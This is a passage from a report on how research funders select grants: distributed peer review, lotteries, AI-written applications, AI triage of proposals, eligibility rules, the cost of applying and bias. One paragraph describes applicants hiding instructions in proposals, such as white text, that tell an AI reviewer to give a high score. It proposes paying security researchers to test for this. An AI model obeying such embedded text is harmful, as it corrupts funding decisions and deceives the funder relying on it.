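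The Volkswagen Foundation ran both methods on the same 140 proposals from a humanities and cultural studies call. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the experiment. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) reports the times.

| | Fellow applicants | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 323 | 8 |
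| Duration | 6 weeks | 13 to 14 weeks |
| Review time per proposal | median of 12.33 hours | 45 minutes to 4 hours |
| Proposals recommended | 10 | 11 |

The two methods had three recommended proposals in common. If each had chosen at random, they would have shared 0.8 on average, with about a 3% chance of sharing three or more. The methods therefore agreed more than expected by chance, but most of the winners depended on which method the foundation used.

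The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* describes a "high level of agreement" because eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the final panel stage. This reading is generous, since the panel discussed 42 proposals, according to slides by Stafford (2025), and reaching it was much easier than winning. The result fits the evidence that reviewers agree on which proposals are reasonably good but not on which are best.

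The applicants' own choices weren't very stable either. *Applicants as Reviewers* reports that an average of 5.49 of the ten winners kept their place when the data was repeatedly resampled. Only 8.87% of the variation in scores came from differences between proposals, while 20.04% came from some reviewers being stricter than others. With about ten reviews per proposal, that implies a reliability of about 0.49, well below the 0.7 that UKRI found with nine. Adjusting for reviewers' strictness might help, though it is hard to judge how strict a reviewer is from only four or five reviews.

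The foundation reports that review time per person fell by about 60%, or by 87% if the panel meeting is included. But far more people took part. The applicants spent roughly 1,700 hours reviewing, at 12.33 hours per proposal, compared with between about 100 and 560 hours for the panel, not counting its meeting. Distributed peer review therefore saves time for the funder and its experts but takes more of researchers' time overall.

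Applicants mostly accepted this process. Beforehand, 74% trusted it to be fair and fund the best research, according to the Volkswagen Foundation. Afterwards, 83% of the winners and 60% of the losers were positive about taking part in such a call again. Benson Marshall and colleagues also note little sign of widespread cheating, although trimming made cheating less useful.

The foundation funded all 18 proposals that either method recommended. Comparing the projects' results in a few years would be worthwhile, but seven chosen only by applicants and eight chosen only by the panel are too few to show which method picks better research.

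### UKRI's wider use of the method

The UK government has decided to introduce distributed peer review across all of UKRI's research councils, according to *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which carried out the Volkswagen study. UKRI's plans, which it began to introduce in October 2026, limit the increase in distributed peer review to "suitable high-volume opportunities", so most calls may keep their usual reviewers. UKRI wants to at least halve grant processing times by 2031.

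UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* also describes a hybrid that UKRI tried for the £5 million Pioneer Awards in biology. Applicants reviewed each other's proposals, and an independent expert panel then assessed the most competitive ones. The panel restores the discussion that distributed peer review lacks, but it takes up some of the time saved.

The government also uses the method to allocate computing time for AI research. Under its *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), applicants review up to five proposals and should write at least 250 words on each.

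### Using these methods for AI safety

The nearest thing to an AI safety call with distributed peer review is UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, which closed on 20 October 2026. It offers up to £10 million for research on explaining how AI systems work, including mechanistic interpretability. UKRI pays at most £482,000 per project, so the call could fund about 20 projects at the maximum amount. Projects must start on 1 February 2027, and it is too early to judge the results.

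The AI Safety Institute's Systemic Safety Grants are the nearest case to a lottery. The institute kept the option of drawing lots for the shortlist, but in its published account of the selection it mentions only reviewers and a panel.

A wide draw would work badly for most AI safety programmes. The British Academy made 456 small grants in 2025–26, so one poor project hardly matters. By contrast, the Alignment Project's average grant was 45 times the Academy's maximum, and India's second call made only five awards. A draw for five places could easily select three versions of the same idea, unless the funder held a separate draw for each theme. The funder would also need to remove dangerous proposals before the draw, because a low threshold could let them into the pool.

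A lottery limited to proposals near the funding cutoff would be much safer. AISI could have funded the top 50 of its 101 full proposals outright, chosen the last ten by lottery from the next 20, and checked on those 20 teams two years later. If nine of the ten winners but only three of the ten losers had done the research, the gap would probably not be due to luck, and AISI would have good evidence that its money made a difference.

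Distributed peer review makes secrets harder to protect, because about eight competitors read each proposal. UKRI forbids reviewers to share or copy what they read and tells them to destroy any downloads. But reviewers can still remember a rival's good idea, which is a concern for the Alignment Project because it accepts applications from companies. Proposals on dangerous capabilities are a greater worry, because someone could submit a plausible application mainly to read other people's plans for getting past a model's safeguards. Applicants could put such details in an annex that only a vetted panel reads, but their fellow applicants would then be scoring an incomplete proposal.

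Newcomers also make review by fellow applicants harder. CoARA's *Distributed Peer-Review* recommends the method for single disciplines or well-defined themes, where applicants share standards and vocabulary. The mathematicians, economists and other newcomers whom AISI invited could judge the methods of their own fields well, but might not know that an idea had already failed. The most popular research agenda would also supply the most reviewers. If reviewers preferred their own kind of work, that agenda's share of the money would depend partly on how many people applied to work on it.

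The best place to try distributed peer review is probably the first screening, where AISI had more than 800 short expressions of interest to read. If each applicant spent 15 minutes on each of eight submissions, the reading would take them two hours, and every submission would get eight independent readings. If these reviewers were as consistent as those in the fellowship trial, averaging eight scores would give a reliability of about 0.64, compared with 0.40 for three. Experts could then check the top few hundred for safety concerns and for good ideas that newcomers had misjudged. AISI could first run this alongside its usual screening, without letting applicants' scores affect awards, and compare the two shortlists.

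## Applications and reviews written with AI

Researchers increasingly use large language models such as ChatGPT to write grant proposals. Applying now takes less work, so funders receive more proposals and can infer less about an applicant from how well a proposal is written. Some funders have responded by limiting applications, and a few have started using AI to assess them.

### The growth in applications

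Applications to 12 research funders rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* Most of the growth therefore came in 2025, when applications rose by about a third. The increase from 2022 to 2025 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

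Applications to most of the large EU schemes have kept rising. Most of the latest figures come from The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*, and the 2025 fellowship figure comes from the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). The European Research Council (ERC), which runs four of the five schemes below, funds projects that researchers propose themselves.

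| Scheme | Earlier call | Latest call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie fellowships | 17,066 (2025) | 21,627 (2026) | +27% |
| ERC Starting Grants | about 4,800 (2026) | 7,710 (2027) | +60% |
| ERC Synergy Grants | about 710 (2025) | 957 (2026) | +34% |
| ERC Advanced Grants | 2,534 (2024) | 3,458 (2026) | +36% |
| ERC Consolidator Grants | about 2,320 (2024) | 3,060 (2026) | +32% |

Consolidator applications fell slightly in the last of those two years, so the growth isn't universal.

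In the previous round of Starting Grants, the ERC funded 421 projects, or about 9% of applications. It now expects to fund about 373, or 5%, partly because the planned budget has fallen from €705 million to €594 million (ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*). If it could fund 421 projects again, the success rate would still be only 5.5%, so most of the fall in the rate is due to the extra applications.

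More applications also make each decision less reliable unless the funder finds more reviewers. A funder that could get three reviews per proposal in 2022 could get only 1.9 after a 57% rise in applications. If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.18, as in UKRI's fellowship trial, the reliability of the average score would fall from 0.40 to 0.30.

AI safety calls have run too rarely to show a trend in application numbers. India's second Safe and Trusted AI call drew far fewer applications than its first, although AI tools had improved in the meantime. The two calls had different themes, and a call's design can affect its application numbers more than the general growth in applications does.

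### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute, did the 12-funder analysis. Wilsdon notes that the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and thinks AI probably explains a significant part of them. But Rees and Wilsdon wrote that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" whether or how AI use caused the changes, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

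NIH (2025) found that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, an Australian researcher describes nearly finishing a medical research application in two hours. The researcher gave an AI tool the funder's criteria, advice on good applications, and the title and aim of an earlier failed bid, then used about 20 more prompts to make minor improvements. The result was clearer than the researcher's own version. These individual cases don't show how many people use AI this way.

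Other causes certainly contributed. Agence Europe's *EU research grants attract a record 17,058 applications from scientists worldwide* (2025) attributes that year's jump in Marie Curie applications to Choose Europe, a campaign to attract foreign scientists. For the latest Starting Grants, the ERC let researchers apply up to ten years after finishing their doctorate, instead of two to seven years after. That change covered only Starting and Consolidator Grants, so it can't explain the growth in applications for Advanced and Synergy Grants.

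Funding pressure is another cause of the growth in applications. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that researchers face more pressure to win certain grants as other opportunities disappear. Rejected applicants also reapply, and the 2025 Marie Curie call alone rejected more than 15,000. Applications to UKRI rose by over 80% in seven years (Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*), a period that began well before ChatGPT was released. AI probably explains a large part of the recent growth, but the 57% figure reflects all these causes.

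### Why cheap writing weakens selection

A convincing proposal used to take weeks of work and some understanding of the subject. People with a weak idea or little knowledge had more trouble writing one, and many didn't try. A good proposal was therefore evidence of its author's knowledge and the strength of the idea. AI can now write much of a proposal for anyone, including people who could not do the project.

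According to Rees, AI causes "quality compression", in which the worst proposals improve while the best stay about as good as before (Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026)). Reviews then become less reliable, as they do whenever proposals are closer in quality.

Whether lower reliability is a loss depends on what the writing used to show. Suppose differences in ideas explain a fifth of the variation in three reviewers' average scores, differences in writing explain another fifth, and random disagreement explains the rest. Now suppose AI makes everyone's writing equally good.

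| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average score | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with merit, if only the idea matters | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with merit, if the writing also showed skills the project needs | 0.63 | 0.35 |

If good writing was only polish, reviewers now agree less but choose slightly better, because style no longer distracts them. A mathematician with a strong idea and poor English gets a fairer hearing. If good writing showed that the applicant could plan an experiment and foresee problems, the funder loses nearly half of what the scores told it. (The last row gives the idea and those skills equal weight.)

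Most calls for proposals probably fall in between. The loss of evidence should be greatest in the parts of a form that test applicants' understanding, such as the plan, the risks and the explanation of why the research would make AI safer. In the Alignment Project, coaching by Research Sponsors had already made this evidence less clear.

### Has the text really become less informative?

Among the funders that Rees and Wilsdon studied, the share of applications that fell short of the quality threshold dropped from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. This is consistent with AI improving the weakest applications, but the comparison starts four years before ChatGPT was released, and reviewers may have become more lenient.

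Scores in the Marie Curie fellowships also seem to bunch near the top. The EU funded 1,610 of the 16,836 proposals it evaluated in the 2025 call, according to the European Commission's *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026). It certified another 9,847 as excellent but had no money for them (ERA Portal Austria, *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers*, 2026). Including the funded proposals, 68% were rated excellent, about seven for every fellowship. The label therefore doesn't help much in choosing winners. Without the same figure for earlier years, this doesn't show that AI made the label less useful.

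Mari Moora, vice-rector for research at the University of Tartu and a former ERC panel member, thinks reviewers can still recognise AI-written proposals. She told ERR News that she had seen many more proposals that seemed largely AI-written, and that they were dull, poor and short of original ideas. She thinks a good idea in a well-written application has about the same chance as before. Her experience is useful evidence, but she could only count the AI-written proposals she recognised, and any that used AI well would have looked like other good proposals.

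The ERC could quite easily test whether written scores have become less informative, because its panels judge proposals on paper before interviewing the shortlisted applicants. If the scores have become less informative, they should predict interview results less well in 2026 than in 2021. The ERC would need to allow for any change in how narrow the shortlist is.

### AI use in proposals to US agencies

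The best evidence on how AI affects proposals comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The study uses about 5,700 confidential NSF and NIH applications, including rejected ones, from two large US universities, and about 131,000 public award records. The records cover 2021 to 2025.

Researchers estimated AI use by having a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, measuring how its word choices differed from the originals, and looking for the same differences in later abstracts. Estimated use rose sharply from 2023, but not evenly. One group of applicants used almost no AI, while in the other group about 10 to 15% of the text showed signs of it.

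They also measured how much each abstract differed from what the same agency had funded the year before. Abstracts with more AI involvement were less distinctive, in both applications and awards. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points for NSF awards and four for NIH awards. An average project would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 45th, a small change for one project but one that could matter across a whole programme.

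Qian and colleagues compared each researcher's proposals with that researcher's other proposals, so the result doesn't just mean that less original people use AI. They also found that having AI rewrite the 2021 abstracts hardly changed how distinctive they were, so the measure seems to capture the ideas and not only the style. But researchers may turn to AI mainly for projects that were already conventional, in which case AI use didn't cause the conventional ideas.

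At NIH, applications with high AI use were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low AI use. There was no statistically significant link at NSF, but the sample had only about 1,600 NSF applications, compared with 4,100 for NIH, so it could more easily have missed a real effect. NIH projects with more AI use also produced about 5% more papers, but there was no detectable increase in highly cited papers.

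These results are a concern for AI safety funders, which often ask for new ideas. If using AI makes proposals more like those a funder has already supported, later applicants to the Alignment Project could end up proposing work similar to its first 60 awards. AISI could check for this in any future round by measuring how similar the new proposals are to those 60.

### Limits on applications

The most direct response to growing numbers of applications is to limit how often people can apply. Since September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications per principal investigator in a calendar year, counting resubmissions. NIH says few researchers ever exceeded that number. The cap stops one person from sending 40 applications, but the total can still rise if thousands of people each send one more than before.

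The same notice rules out applications that AI has "substantially developed", because NIH doesn't consider them the applicant's original ideas. NIH can suspend or end a grant if it detects AI use after the award. Rees objects that such bans are unenforceable because detection tools produce many false positives. If AI substantially wrote 50 of 1,000 applications, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 45 of the AI-written applications and about 48 others, so a funder should not reject an applicant because of a flag alone.

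Other funders limit how many applications each institution can submit. AI Forge, for example, accepts one abstract per university. Salmon notes that this shifts some of the selection to universities, which may be worse at it.

On 16 April 2026, the ERC announced that unsuccessful applicants would have to wait a year longer than before to reapply. Leptin (2026), in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, wrote that the ERC's 91 panels had worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but that some now faced more than 250. The ERC had already added panel members and streamlined the process.

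More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter against the ERC's stricter resubmission rules (The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules*). One concern was that the rules would "discourage bold ideas" (Times Higher Education's *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry*, 2026). On 29 April the ERC (2026) dropped the longer waits for its main individual grants but kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants. The 60% increase came in the next Starting Grant call.

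The scientists had a good point. When reviewers agree so little, a low score is partly bad luck, and a waiting period penalises the applicant a second time. People with unusual ideas are most at risk because their scores vary most. But the ERC's problem was real, and withdrawing the waiting period left panels with even more to read. It would be fairer to apply one only to proposals that every reviewer had rated poorly. In AI safety, even a one-year wait could be severe, since a programme may not exist a year later.

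### Shorter forms, interviews and track record

Shorter forms save reviewers time and leave less room for polished AI-written filler. But they are quicker to complete, so they can bring in more applications, and 300 words leave applicants little space to show understanding. They work best when the funder uses them as a rough filter and soon asks for something harder to fake.

UKRI plans to use in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards (UKRI). An applicant who doesn't understand the proposal will struggle when an interviewer asks what would happen if the main assumption failed. Interviewing each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted applicants for half an hour, with three interviewers, would take about 150 hours of interviewer time. Interviewing all 800 applicants would take 1,200 hours, which makes interviews impractical for the first screening. Interviews also favour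 people who are confident in spoken English.

Rees and Wilsdon would put less weight on the written proposal and more on the researchers and their earlier work, because AI can't invent ten years of completed projects. The main objection is that a good record partly reflects earlier funding. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants with nearly identical scores. Those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much in later funding as those who narrowly missed one. Rees and Wilsdon suggest reserving some money to counter this. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, so that people without data or partners can develop their ideas enough for a funder to judge them.

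Publication lists may also become less useful for judging applicants. Qian and colleagues cite evidence that the number of preprints rose sharply as researchers adopted language models, so a funder that counts papers would have the same problem as one that rewards good prose. Reading one earlier piece of work closely seems safer than counting many, and a newcomer could offer a small experiment or a piece of software instead.

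Funders can also accept that they can't rank so many good proposals, and use lotteries or have applicants review each other's proposals.

### The CRANE call and AI rejection

Dedicated AI safety calls don't appear to have published clear rules on AI use by both applicants and assessors. The closest call with such rules came from CRANE, a UK cybersecurity research network funded by EPSRC. In June 2026, CRANE offered about £580,000 for pilot projects on subjects including the integrity of AI systems and human control over them.

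CRANE (2026) allowed applicants to use AI but held them responsible for the content. It said it might use AI "in initial assessment", but promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking. It then used AI to reject half of the proposals before anyone had read them (Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, September 2026). After a backlash, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications (Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

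Few applicants would have understood from CRANE's notice that a machine alone might reject them, although CRANE could argue that it kept to the notice's wording, since the panel still ranked the remaining applications. A funder that plans to let a machine reject applications should say so plainly in its call and offer a human reading on request.

Using AI to reject proposals may also harm the choice of projects, depending on how accurate the AI is. The table shows how many of the best 10% of proposals a funder would lose by using a single score to reject the lower half, assuming scores and quality are normally distributed.

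| Who gives the score | Correlation with quality | Share of the best 10% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random rejection) | 0 | 50% |
| A weak AI system | 0.3 | 29% |
| One human reviewer, reliability 0.18 | 0.42 | 21% |
| A better AI system | 0.5 | 16% |
| A very good AI system | 0.7 | 5% |

One human reviewer would also reject about a fifth of the best proposals, so a good AI system could do better. But the correlations for AI are invented, and CRANE's system could belong in any of those rows. A funder could check by having people read a random sample of the rejected proposals before sending any decisions. If the readers would shortlist many of them, the funder should not use the system to reject anyone.

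AI carries less risk in administrative tasks. It can check whether an applicant has attached a budget or named an eligible lead organisation, and a person can quickly verify each problem it finds. It can also suggest reviewers whose publications match a proposal. A poor match wastes time but doesn't cause anyone to be rejected. Staff would still need to check for conflicts of interest.

### Testing AI against human panels

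Chemistry World reports that UKRI is opening data on up to 2,000 past proposals to explore whether generative AI could reduce reviewers' workload. The researchers, a University of Sheffield team led by Mike Thelwall, are testing whether AI can predict the outcomes of peer review, according to AcademicJobs' *The Growing Tide of AI in UK Grant Proposals*. UKRI also plans a trial with the UK Metascience Unit to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. Neither project appears to have published results yet.

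Such tests are worth doing, but their results will be hard to interpret. If three reviewers' average score has a reliability of 0.4, even an AI system that knew each proposal's quality exactly would correlate with that average at only 0.63, so a correlation of 0.5 would be impressive. UKRI could get a clearer answer from its AI fellowships, where about eight or nine applicants scored each proposal. If the average of their scores had a reliability of 0.7, the maximum correlation would rise to 0.84.

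High agreement between AI and past panels could also mislead. UKRI publishes its awards, so a model's training data may include the list of winning projects or the papers they produced. The model may also have learned to prefer famous universities, as some reviewers do. The researchers should use proposals more recent than the training data, remove names where possible, and check how the model treats newcomers. Agreement with past panels shows only that AI can imitate them. Testing whether it picks better research would require results from projects that the AI and the panel judged differently.

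The Estonian Research Council plans a similar test and has already met resistance. In ERR News' *Prorector*, Moora asks whether proposals would go to outside AI companies and how an applicant could challenge a decision that AI had influenced. She also expects researchers to start writing for the algorithm. The first two concerns have practical answers, such as running the model on the council's own computers and requiring a person to justify each decision. Writing for the algorithm is harder to prevent, because an applicant with access to a similar model can revise a proposal until it scores well.

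### Reviewers who use AI without permission

Reviewers can also use AI on their own initiative. In 2023 NIH prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly to protect confidential text. Such bans are as hard to enforce as bans on applicants' use of AI. In September 2026 the appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation said it had good grounds to suspect that reviewers had written assessments with AI (srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*).

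A reviewer who pastes a proposal into a commercial AI service may expose unpublished ideas to the company that runs it. In AI safety, that company may also be the subject of the proposal. A plan to show that its safeguards fail would then reach the company before the research began. The reviewer would also be using the company's own model to help judge the project, a conflict of interest that declaration forms are unlikely to cover.

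Shared bias is less visible, because reviewers who rely on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes and so agree with each other. Averaging their scores can't remove those mistakes. Suppose nine reviewers each have a reliability of 0.18, and half of their error comes from a model they all use. The average of their scores would appear to have a reliability of 0.93, but its true reliability would be about 0.28, lower than that of three reviewers working independently. If applicants use the same model too, the model may favour text like its own, and Rees fears that funders would then be measuring how well AI imitates past winners.

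Applicants can also attack an AI reviewer directly by hiding an instruction in a proposal that tells the model to give a high score. For example, the software would read white text on a white page that a person wouldn't see. Funders can remove hidden text, but an applicant could phrase an instruction to look like part of the proposal. Calls for AI safety proposals are especially exposed because some applicants study such attacks professionally. A funder that wants to use AI on such a call could first pay a few of these applicants to try to fool the system.

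## Who can apply, what it costs them and who wins

Some researchers never have a proposal reviewed, because a call's rules exclude them or because applying takes more time or money than they have. Both problems affect small charities and independent researchers more than universities. Universities lead many of the winning projects, but funders publish too little about their applicants for anyone to tell whether the selection is biased. The best evidence on bias comes from medical research, where women did worse when reviewers focused on the scientist rather than the proposed research.

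### Rules for each type of applicant

The Alignment Project took applications from any country, while IndiaAI's stress-testing call was open only to organisations based in India.

| Applicant | Alignment Project | IndiaAI stress-testing call |
|---|---|---|
| University | eligible for its own country's main research funding | existing laboratory with computers and staff; relevant publications; led by regular faculty |
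| Charity or other non-profit | registered as a non-profit where it is based | eligible, with no further conditions listed |
| Company | extra terms from the funders; investment possible instead of a grant; UK subsidy limit may apply | at least 51% owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin; not a foreign subsidiary; registered, in most cases for two years; expertise in AI |
| Independent researcher | needs a host organisation | no route listed |

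In the Alignment Project, the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host for the whole length of the grant, so a researcher whose contract ended sooner would have needed an extension. Independent researchers could apply, and the AI Security Institute said it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money, but it didn't say whether that organisation would have to employ them. The funding agreement ends if the researcher moves to another university.

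Companies face a further limit under the UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022. An organisation that sells goods or services on a market may count as an enterprise. AISI warned that an enterprise could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years. If the new award counts towards the limit, even a company with no earlier grants couldn't accept one of the larger awards. The limit generally doesn't apply to charities, but a charity that sells model testing to AI companies might count as an enterprise too.

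The venture capital offered to for-profit applicants could suit a start-up with a product to sell, but is little use to a company that wants to give away a safety test, because investors need a return. The Challenge Fund avoided this problem by accepting only academic institutions and non-profits, according to UK AISI.

Private funders can be more flexible about who can apply. Foresight Institute accepts applications for its *Secure AI Grant* from individuals as well as organisations, and asks companies to explain why they need a grant.

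### Which rules protect public money?

Registration checks and audited accounts make fraud harder, and the subsidy limit makes it harder for a government to help one company undercut its rivals. India's ownership rule is presumably meant to keep public money and the resulting tools in Indian hands. It doesn't assess the quality of a company's work, so it would exclude a strong Indian team that had sold half of its start-up to foreign investors.

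IndiaAI's laboratory requirement mainly favours established institutions. IndiaAI provides no computing and won't pay for computers, so it has some reason to check that applicants already have them. But a new research group that rents its computing could do the same work and still not meet the requirement. The two-year registration rule gives officials a history to check, but it shuts out new companies. AISI puts newcomers at a milder disadvantage by not paying for training, because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already.

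Limits on overheads also affect organisations differently. IndiaAI caps overheads at 5% of the budget, or ₹500,000 on a ₹1 crore grant. A university can cover any shortfall from its other income, but a small charity may have no other income. The Alignment Project covers all eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration.

AISI's practice of paying in arrears protects public money well, but it is much harder on small charities than on universities. Suppose a charity wins the average award of £450,000 and spends £37,500 a month for a year. If each payment arrives a month after the end of the month it covers, the charity must spend £75,000 of its own money before the first payment arrives. If a problem with a report delays that payment by another two months, the charity needs £150,000. A large university could easily cover these sums, but a charity with £50,000 in reserves would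 run out of money in the second month, even without the delay.

IndiaAI seems to pay at least partly in advance, because its terms require grantees to report interest earned on the grant and refund unspent money. AISI could pay small organisations quarterly in advance and withhold the next payment if a report was missing. It would then risk £112,500 at a time on an average one-year grant.

### The cost of applying

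Applicants bear most of the cost of selection. For *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (2026), Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members in four UK schemes for medicine, engineering and physical sciences. The median lead applicant spent 25 days on an application, and the median co-investigator spent six. Including reviewers' and panel members' time, each application cost £24,445 on average, of which applicants bore 89%. Only 11% of those invited responded, and people who found the process a burden may have been more likely to do so.

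The total cost of applications, as a share of the money awarded, is

cost per application / (average grant × success rate)

In the UK schemes, the average request was £849,030 and the success rate 23%, which gives about 13%.

Other surveys also found that proposals take weeks of work. Schweiger (2023), in *Can’t We Do Better?*, found that an Austrian energy research proposal took about 50 working days, or about 300 days for each one funded. Schweiger also cites an Australian survey, in which a new medical proposal took an average of 38 days, and *To Apply or Not to Apply*, a survey of American astronomers and psychologists, in which a proposal took the whole team about 22 days. AI tools have probably reduced these times since.

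The example below uses the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 and values a day of an applicant's time at £400. It compares a short application that takes five days with a full proposal that takes 25.

| | Short application | Full proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate 7.5%: days of work per award | 67 | 333 |
| Cost per award | £27,000 | £133,000 |
| Share of the grant | 6% | 30% |
| Success rate 1%: days of work per award | 500 | 2,500 |
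| Cost per award | £200,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Share of the grant | 44% | 222% |

When a funder requires full proposals and accepts 1% of them, applicants together spend more than twice as much on applying as the winners receive. The two amounts are equal at a success rate of about 2.2%. India's first Safe and Trusted AI call funded 8 of more than 2,000 proposals. If each proposal took only ten days to prepare, applicants spent 2,500 days per award, which is more than 11 years of work for one person.

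The Alignment Project's two-stage process saved applicants a lot of time. At five days each, 800 expressions of interest took 4,000 days. If each of the 101 shortlisted applicants then spent another 20 days, the total was about 6,000 days, worth £2.4 million, or 9% of the £27 million awarded. Full proposals from all 800, at 25 days each, would have taken 20,000 days. Expressions of interest still made up two-thirds of the 6,000 days because so many applicants wrote them. Pollitt and colleagues cite a similar pattern in New Zealand, where first-stage proposals took up three-quarters of applicants' writing time.

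Some of this time is useful even to applicants who lose. In the UK survey, 80% of applicants said that applying had at least some benefit for their scientific thinking, and 85% said it helped them develop collaborations. However, nearly half of the 63 people who wrote comments about the benefits saw none apart from the possible funding.

Applying also takes some people longer than others. People who had submitted one to three applications in the previous three years spent a median of 21 days on an application, compared with 13 for those who had submitted eight or more. Women and non-white applicants also spent longer, even after Pollitt and colleagues adjusted for experience and other factors. University staff can often get help with drafts and budgets from a research office, which independent researchers don't have.

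Small grants may not be worth a long application. At a 7.5% success rate, an application for £50,000 brings in £3,750 on average, which pays for about nine days of work. A funder that wants small organisations to apply for small grants should keep the form very short.

### Who won

The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and its 60 awards went to eight countries. Some of the money was tied to a country. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects each receive up to $165,000 a year.

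Luck alone probably doesn't explain why so few countries won. If the other 34 countries had sent only one application each, a random draw of 60 winners from 800 applications would have left them all without an award about 7% of the time. If they had sent 80 between them, the chance would have been about 0.1%. Their proposals may have been weaker, more of their organisations may have failed the background checks, or reviewers may have preferred institutions they knew. The published totals are consistent with any of these explanations.

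The same problem arises with individual universities. At least three of the 60 projects involve Stanford researchers: the training project that UK AISI described, and two more in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees*. AISI set no limit on applications per institution. Three awards would match the average success rate if Stanford sent 40 applications, but would be far above it if Stanford sent four.

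India's second call chose five projects involving nine organisations, according to the Press Information Bureau:

- five public technical institutes (the Indian Institutes of Technology at Jodhpur, Madras, Mandi and Kharagpur, and the Indian Institute of Information Technology at Dharwad)
- two civil society organisations, Digital Futures Lab and Karya
- one company, Globals ITES
- one state forensic service, in Himachal Pradesh.

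Universities are the first-named organisation on 17 of the 20 Systemic Safety Grants projects. The other three are the Alan Turing Institute, the company Newtons Tree and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, a government regulator. UK AISI reports that universities, businesses and non-profits all applied, but not how many of each, so their success rates can't be compared. Universities had a higher success rate than other applicants only if they sent fewer than 85% of the applications.

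### Why counts of winners can't show bias

Even a full breakdown of applicants wouldn't show whether a funder favours one group, because different groups apply for different things. Suppose a funder supports 20% of proposals on one theme and 5% on another. Universities send 80 proposals on the first theme and 20 on the second, while charities send 20 and 80. Universities would win 17 awards and charities 8, although the funder supported both groups at the same rate within each theme.

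*Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, a study of 38,250 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation, found that women received lower scores than men. The gap shrank once the analysis allowed for other factors, partly because fewer women applied from the highest-scoring institutions and fields, such as mathematics and physics. Adjusting for such factors can hide unfairness if earlier discrimination kept women out of these fields.

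Success rates alone can't show whether reviewers are fair, because proposals differ in quality. A group with weaker proposals should win less often, and if reviewers are harsher on a group but only its strongest members apply, its success rate can still look normal. Kyogoku and Wada (2023), in *Male applicants are more likely to be awarded fellowships than female applicants*, found that men did better in all five categories of a Japanese fellowship scheme, but they present this as a description of the gap, not a test for bias.

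The British Academy can compare the ethnic backgrounds of applicants and winners, while AISI and IndiaAI haven't published such a comparison. To separate bias from differences in quality, a funder needs an experiment, or a rule change that works like one.

### Judging the scientist or the science

The Canadian Institutes of Health Research made such a change in 2014, when it split its funding for researchers' own ideas into two programmes. Reviewers explicitly assessed the lead scientist's calibre in one and concentrated on the proposed research in the other. *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* (Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2019) compared how men and women did in each, using 23,918 applications submitted between 2011 and 2016 by 7,093 people, 37% of them women.

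After adjustment for age and research field, women's chance of success was 0.9 percentage points lower than men's when reviewers focused on the science, and 4 points lower when they focused on the scientist. The 0.9-point gap was small enough to be due to chance.

This is strong evidence that the focus of a review affects who wins, but it doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced. Applicants chose which programme to enter, so the women in one may have differed from those in the other. Women may also have had shorter records because they had received less funding earlier. If so, reviewers could have judged the records accurately and still prolonged that disadvantage. *Gender gaps in research funding are due to less favorable assessment* (2019), a press release on the study, notes that the study had no data on applicants' race or disability.

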